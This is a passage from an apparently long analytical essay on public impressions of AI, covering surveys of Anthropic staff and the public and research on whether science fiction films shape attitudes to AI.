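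The word "slop" spread over the same period. In the eighteenth century it meant soft mud, later food waste for pigs, and then rubbish in general. In May 2024, about a week before Google's summaries reached the whole country, the programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that it was a good name for unwanted AI-generated content. He compared it to "spam", which had given people a way to say what was wrong with junk email. By then social networks were filling up with odd computer-made pictures, and many people wanted a word for them. In December 2025 the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year, defining it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI.

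People who call AI output "slop" are complaining about its quality and about having to see it at all. A picture of a kitten in a spacesuit can be slop even though it contains no false statement that anyone would believe. Few people would use the word for a chatbot's wrong date for a battle if they had asked the question themselves. "Slop" therefore belongs mostly with "unwelcome" among the four impressions, and using it as evidence that people think AI is inaccurate repeats the confusion in the polls.

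Pollsters don't seem to have asked how many people remember the glue or the invented books, so we can only guess how these stories affected opinion. They were probably memorable because each is funny and takes one sentence to tell. People rarely talk about a chatbot's correct answers, though these are far more common.

### Do impressions lag behind capability?

AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so a person who formed an opinion from the pizza story could now be badly out of date. The best test of this is probably a pair of surveys from Anthropic, which Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, published in October. They asked the American public and Anthropic's own staff mostly the same questions. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, gives the details:

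- The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online from 11 to 23 August.
- Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August, and 1,334 answered.
- Both groups considered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. For each, they chose when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company actually used it.

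The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. This counts against the idea that the public's view of AI still dates from 2024, at least among people who join online panels and had an opinion. Between 12% and 21% of the public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out.

Among responding staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The public's figure excludes "don't know" answers, and including them would lower it to between about 31% and 34% (39% of 79% and 39% of 88%). On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own working hours by 2030, while Americans with jobs expected 28%.

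Sacher and colleagues think Anthropic's staff and the public have had different experiences of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. People whose jobs have changed that much in a year or two will expect more change. But Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in fast progress, and many presumably joined because they already believed in it.

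So far, events have matched the staff's expectations better than the public's. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, about three months after the survey. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof is surely a discovery of that rank. The public's expectations may be moving closer to the staff's. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question.

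These surveys may miss another kind of lag. On Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, Google's small, fast model did far worse than OpenAI's best one. People who know AI mainly from free chatbots and search summaries are probably using models closer to the small one. They could be right about the products they use and still underestimate AI. Users may also not know how to get the best out of a good model, since the Pew Research Center found that only about one adult in five felt highly confident using chatbots.

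Experts outside the companies are also more hopeful than the public, but mostly about whether AI will do good. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the public expected AI to be good for jobs, while 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected it to be good for medical care. Someone can agree with an expert about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about who will benefit.

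Public opinion of AI can also change faster than the technology does. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably at the start of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of that change may be due to chance, and the rest could be a reaction to the news.

### The public's AI and the fictional machine

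The YouGov survey listed 20 possible harms from AI. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article about the results, notes that Americans worried far more often about people misusing AI for crime, surveillance or terrorism than about AI acting on its own. The fear Yam describes, that AI can't be controlled, fits Colossus, the M-5 or HAL, but the more common fear is of people like Ben Finney, who tampered with the records in "Court Martial".

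Other worries are closer to the old stories. In the YouGov sample, 56% feared the kind of dependence on machines that Asimov imagined in "The Feeling of Power". Landru keeps the peace by taking away creativity, and 64% of Rainie and Anderson's respondents chose the statement that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The only other option was an optimistic one, so the share who firmly believe this is probably lower. Patients who want a doctor to make the final decision are asking for what Kirk's lawyer demanded from the court.

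Expectations about accuracy and conversation have reversed. HAL's crew relied on its facts until the antenna fault, whereas people now complain that AI products produce too much rubbish. The Canadians of 1971 were readier to believe in an accurate computer than in one that could think. Today's users talk to a machine as if to a colleague and then, if they are careful, check what it told them. A wrong answer from a chatbot is also an ordinary nuisance, while in the classic stories one error is enough to take the machine out of service.

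People's hopes have changed less. Asked to choose from 17 things AI might do, 48% of the YouGov sample put curing diseases such as cancer in their top three, while providing therapy or easing loneliness came last. The Illinois students of the early 1980s also liked computers least as counsellors. But people's behaviour is already moving away from that view, since one in ten American adults told Pew in February that they used chatbots for emotional support.

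## Whether films and novels shape attitudes to AI

In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% answered with science fiction. Thirty-five people mentioned *The Terminator* or its murderous computer network, Skynet, and ten mentioned HAL or *2001*.

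People clearly think of films when they think of AI, but someone can think of Skynet first and still expect nothing like it to happen. It is much harder to find out whether people would have different attitudes if they had never come across these stories.

### Cultivation and narrative transportation

*Cultivation*, one of the two main theories of how fiction could shape attitudes to AI, dates from the 1970s. According to this theory, long exposure to a kind of media moves people's beliefs towards the picture it gives. The theory was originally about television as a whole, and researchers later applied it to single genres. Someone who watches two science fiction episodes a week for twenty years sees about 2,000 of them. If the ship's computer gives the right answer in nearly all of these, the viewer may come to think that computers are nearly always right, although no episode argued for it.

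*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story, which researchers think makes an audience more open to the beliefs the story carries. A person absorbed in a film is following the characters and doesn't stop to argue with it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which more absorbed viewers were more likely to form beliefs that matched the story.

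Cultivation theory predicts that heavy viewers will differ from light viewers in their attitudes to AI, and that one more film will hardly matter. Transportation theory predicts that a single film could change someone's mind, mostly among people who became absorbed in it.

Cultivation and absorption in a single story could even have opposite effects on how accurate people expect machines to be. Thousands of scenes with a dull, correct computer would teach viewers that machines can be trusted. A viewer absorbed in *2001* watches a crew die after trusting HAL's perfect record, and might well come away expecting machines to fail. The claim that fiction taught people to expect flawless machines therefore fits cultivation better.

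### Surveys of science fiction viewers

The best survey evidence that science fiction frightens people is from 2015. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on fictional robots and AI, describes a representative survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. People who watched more science fiction on television and at the cinema were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The link was moderate and remained after Liang and Lee allowed for demographic differences.

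Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI instead of fear. They asked people whether they favoured developing AI, spending public money on it, and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). After controlling for other differences, they found that science fiction viewers did not differ significantly from other people. When they interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn, watching science fiction did not predict any change in support either. However, people who followed technology news nearly every day had moved about 0.3 points further towards support than people who rarely did.

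Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. In their model, each step up the viewing scale, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, changed later support by:

0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

"News" and "talk" measure how often a person follows technology news and talks about technology, from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Each step of viewing adds 0.20 points for someone who follows the news daily but rarely talks about technology, and subtracts 0.25 points for someone who talks about it daily but ignores the news. At average levels of both habits, each step adds only about 0.01 points, which is why science fiction appeared to have no effect on its own.

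Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable at the time, helps viewers see the hopeful side of fictional AI, while conversation may draw attention to the dangers. This is plausible, but they didn't record which films people watched or what people said to each other. Adding the combined terms also raised the share of variation the model explained only slightly, from 48.5% to 49.3%.

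A team that surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 tried to measure transportation directly by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in science fiction. The team also asked everyone about copying human minds into computers (mind uploading) and making other planets habitable (terraforming). People who watched more science fiction supported both ideas more. Immersion accounted for nearly all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming, but almost none of the link between viewing and support for mind uploading. The team gave people who rarely watched science fiction a zero for immersion without asking them, so the immersion score was partly another measure of viewing.

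None of the study's questions was about AI, so this is indirect evidence at best. But it raises the possibility that frightening films do more than frighten people. In some well-known stories about mind uploading, such as episodes of the television series *Black Mirror*, the technology is used for torture or imprisonment. If such stories increased support for mind uploading, they must have done so by making it exciting.

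All these surveys asked about films and television. The case for novels rests on assuming that books work in the same way.

### People who find films realistic

Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 and asked whether entertainment media (films, television and video games) portray AI realistically. They compared two groups, the 455 people who agreed and the 175 who disagreed.

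| Belief | Among people who found the media realistic | Among people who did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |

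(The first two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer about the belief itself.)

Nader and colleagues write that people who found the media realistic were "nearly 4 times more likely" to see themselves in an affectionate relationship with an AI. The 4 is an odds ratio, which people often misread. Among those who found the media realistic, 153 could imagine such a relationship and 208 could not, giving odds of about 0.74. In the other group, 23 could and 126 could not, giving odds of about 0.18. The percentages who could imagine one, 42% and 15%, differ by a factor of a little under three. This is still a large difference, but smaller than the wording suggests.

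The row closest to film plots, about AI taking over the world, is much weaker than it looks. Nader and colleagues print a p-value of .005 for it, which would mean that if there were no real link, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one survey in 200. But the four counts they print for the row (108 and 347 among people who found the media realistic, 33 and 142 among people who did not) give a p-value of about .19, or roughly one survey in five. The other four rows hold up under the same test.

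The printed figure may come from a test that included neutral people as a third group. In the whole sample, 228 people chose "take over the world" from a list of things AI can do. If everyone answered both questions, 87 of the 592 neutral people (15%) chose it. By the same calculation, neutral people were also less likely than the other two groups to choose job losses (43%) or surveillance (37%), so they seem to have ticked fewer boxes in general. Including them could produce a low p-value even if people who find films realistic are no more worried about a takeover than people who don't.

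Some of Nader and colleagues' results don't fit the idea that films make people fear AI. People who found media portrayals of AI realistic were more optimistic about it and less likely to mention surveillance or lost jobs. The researchers think this is because films are about love and destruction, while the news covers jobs and privacy.

Finding films realistic is also different from watching many of them. Nader and colleagues compared people by where they got their information about AI. Those who relied on entertainment or news were more likely to think that AI could replace jobs, with similar ratios of 1.39 for entertainment and 1.45 for news. Relying on entertainment was not significantly linked to expecting AI to take over the world.

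### Experiments

Surveys can't show whether films changed viewers' attitudes to AI or attracted people who already held those attitudes. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees what, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to what they saw.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young summarised their survey experiment on autonomous weapons in an article for Good Authority, and published it in full in 2018. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. Carpenter and Young varied whether their questions to 1,000 Americans used that label. They also asked half of the sample first about the science fiction films and series they had seen and then about the weapons, and asked the other half in the reverse order.

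The label made no difference, and neither did question order in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the questions about films. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening franchises such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

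Since Young and Carpenter chose the order at random, the reminder probably did affect the fans. But they couldn't choose at random who became a fan, so the link between watching films and opposing the weapons is only a correlation. They conclude that most Americans who dislike these weapons have reasons that don't come from films. Only a few people mentioned science fiction in the survey's open answers.

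Pictures seem to have more effect when the text beside them has the same message. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and others, a team that included some of the same researchers. Participants read a short text that presented AI as either a tool of progress or a danger out of control. Beside the text were images of either menacing AI, such as the robot Ultron from the *Avengers* films and Skynet, or friendly helper robots. Support for AI was highest among people who saw the hopeful text with a friendly robot and lowest among those who saw the alarming text with a menacing one.

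Pintér takes this as a sign that science fiction films could greatly affect public acceptance of AI. That goes too far, because participants saw still images just before answering the questions. The result could help a newspaper editor choose a picture for an article about AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how seeing *The Terminator* twenty years ago affects a person's attitudes now.

The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and showed the others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards, and people with a clearer understanding also linked such robots more closely to themselves. The film seems to have made a strange technology more familiar. However, a clear idea of a robot can still be wrong if it comes from a film.

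Experiments on other kinds of fiction show that a story can change one attitude without changing a related one. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but, contrary to conventional wisdom, did not reduce their trust in politics. A film in which a machine fails may therefore not lower trust in machines.

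Some studies that look like experiments can't show that films affect attitudes. Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article about people and robots, and then answered questions. About 77% thought that machines would fundamentally transform the world by 2030, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér points out that the researchers didn't measure the students' views beforehand, so the films may have changed nothing.

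Newer work has also moved towards messages about real AI products. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) used tweets, some about artists' concerns and outrage, in an experiment on attitudes to AI image generators. The experiment provides evidence about social media, but not about how a film would affect these attitudes.

### Sixty interviews in Budapest

The most detailed evidence on how people use science fiction comes from interviews with 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, reported in *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026). Vicsek and Pinter chose students who were not studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics and did not work in IT. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

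The interviews separated what people could imagine from what they expected. The interviewer asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and robots, and then a very good one, without worrying about how likely either was. Each student also said, at another point, what they thought would really happen. Most earlier research had not made this distinction, so a person who described a robot uprising might have seemed to be predicting one.

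When the students described a bad future, they talked about wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, often citing *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror* as examples. About a third used a title as shorthand, without explaining it. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!"

Participants found a good future with AI much harder to imagine than a bad one. Many hoped that AI would cure diseases or do dangerous work, but they gave few details, and very few mentioned a hopeful film. They mostly imagined conveniences, such as robots that cook and wash up, or a house that obeys spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". They think people want a good future with AI but lack stories about one.

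Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without the interviewer bringing it up, although only 15 said they liked the genre. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it anyway. Films also reached people who had never watched them, through jokes, the internet and conversations with friends. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

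But only two of the students thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought the films exaggerate problems that could be real in a milder form. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, if they expected them at all. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

The two sets of interviews differed most in the students' first-hand experience of AI. Several of the earlier students said they had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't count as real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. Many of the later students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney and based their expectations on those tools. They were more likely to say that films had little effect on their view of AI, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs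 and unfair decisions.

Using AI products had also changed the students' minds about creativity. In 2021 and 2022 they often assumed that AI would not make real art for the foreseeable future. By the second set of interviews hardly anyone assumed this, and some worried that AI was already taking over artists' work. Fictional machines usually lack creativity, so here the students' experience had outweighed what the films showed. Using ChatGPT made the films seem exaggerated to some students, but others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so well.

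These results are convincing about how the students talked, but less convincing about what caused their views. The students' mentions of science fiction were "unprompted" only in that the interviewer hadn't brought it up. The interviewer had asked them to describe a disastrous future with robots, which is a common subject of films. If the question had been about the last mistake a chatbot made, far fewer students might have mentioned *The Matrix*.

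Vicsek and Pinter also interviewed different people each time, so they can't show that any one student relied less on films after trying ChatGPT. With only 30 students in each group, some of the difference could be chance. They don't claim that their sample is representative, and older people who saw *2001* in 1968 might have talked about HAL. But their finding that use of AI competes with fiction is plausible, because the earlier students had little besides fiction to go on.

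### Which came first

Much of the survey evidence would look the same if attitudes to AI influenced what people watch. Suppose that 100 people already fear AI and 100 don't, and that 60 of the fearful ones watch *Black Mirror* but only 30 of the others do. Then 60 of the 90 viewers fear AI, or 67%, compared with 40 of the 110 non-viewers, or 36%. A survey would find a strong link, although the series hadn't changed anyone's mind.

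The table from Nader and colleagues has the same problem. A person who feels they could grow fond of an AI will probably find *Her*, in which a man falls in love with one, more realistic than other people do, even if the film didn't give them the idea.

Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing people twice and looking at how their support had changed. But cultivation is supposed to take years, and their sample had an average age of 49. Any effect of a lifetime of films would already have been present at the first interview, so a six-month follow-up could easily miss it. Support was not significantly linked to viewing in the first interview either, which makes a large effect unlikely.

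Surveys struggle to measure how films shape attitudes to AI because most people have seen at least one film on the subject. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Some of that 19% will have picked up the plots anyway. If nearly everyone has absorbed the same idea of a robot uprising, comparing heavy viewers with light ones will understate the films' effect. Surveys may also overstate it, because people who choose to watch these films may already differ from others in their attitudes to AI. We can't tell from the surveys which error is larger.

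People's own reports don't resolve this. Few can remember accurately how often they watched a kind of film, and fewer can trace an opinion to one. Seven of the Budapest students apparently underestimated how much they drew on science fiction. Others may have overestimated it, since it is easy to say yes when an interviewer asks whether films have influenced you.

The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger has argued that scientists also have a motive for blaming films. Pintér explains her idea of the "sci-fi alibi", which is that experts can dismiss public worries about a technology without discussing them if they attribute those worries to films. In earlier British focus groups on subjects such as stem cells and nanotechnology, Kitzinger and Emma Hughes found that people often mentioned science fiction jokingly or critically, and used it to illustrate their opinions rather than as a source of facts.

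### News and direct use

Films are one of several sources of people's ideas about AI. In July 2019 Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and asked where they had learned about it. Social media came first (45%), followed by television reports (42%) and films or television shows (40%). Only 13% said they had learned about it by using products that contain AI.

The evidence linking news to support for AI is more consistent than the evidence for films. Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that those who got more information about AI from the media supported it more strongly, especially if they felt angry or not very hopeful about it. Information from other people made no significant difference. In *Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* (2024), Li and Zheng surveyed 5,110 people in two rounds and found that social media use predicted more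 positive attitudes to algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars. These studies can't rule out reverse causation either, since people who like technology read more about it.

Journalists and politicians also draw on fiction. Carpenter and Young mention that news outlets used robots from films to illustrate stories about a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. When New York's police acquired robotic dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which very similar machines hunt people. According to Nader and colleagues, members of the City Council mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the decision, and the contract ended in April 2021. The council members might have objected to police robots anyway, but the episode gave them an example that voters would recognise.

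Direct use has grown most since these surveys. When Kelley and colleagues asked, few people thought of AI as something they had used, but by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots. A study from 2020 may therefore overstate how much fiction matters today, when many people can compare a film's version of AI with a product on their phone. Similarly, in an Austrian-led project of 2013 that Pintér reviews, people arrived with hopes and fears partly formed by science fiction and adjusted them once they met a real robot.

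### Danger and accuracy

Almost all of these studies measure whether people fear AI, support it or expect it to take over. These measures suit research on fictional machines that turn on people, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone learned from fiction that machines don't make mistakes.

Nader and colleagues gave people a list of ten abilities, from "feel emotion" to "take over the world", and none of them was about errors. The closest was "think logically and solve problems", which about half of the sample chose, but a machine can think logically and still have its facts wrong. Brewer and colleagues sorted people's first thoughts about AI into categories, and the most common worries were about takeover, surveillance, lost jobs, and AI being scary or uncertain. Neither "it is always right" nor "it is often wrong" was common enough to have its own category.

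There are hints in the interviews. The Budapest students mostly took ideas of conflict and control from films. The later students' worries about misinformation, the closest they came to worrying about accuracy, drew on real AI products. In the focus groups that Nader and colleagues ran before their survey, one person thought the most likely disaster was an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", and contrasted this uneven competence with the machines in films.

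Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could show some people *2001*, others a film with a bumbling robot and others a film with no machines, as Appel did with his humanoid. They could then ask how many of a chatbot's next fifty answers will be right, much as Dietvorst and colleagues did with their forecasting model, and see how much trust each group loses after the chatbot makes a mistake. This would measure only the effect of watching one film, and most participants would already have used a chatbot.
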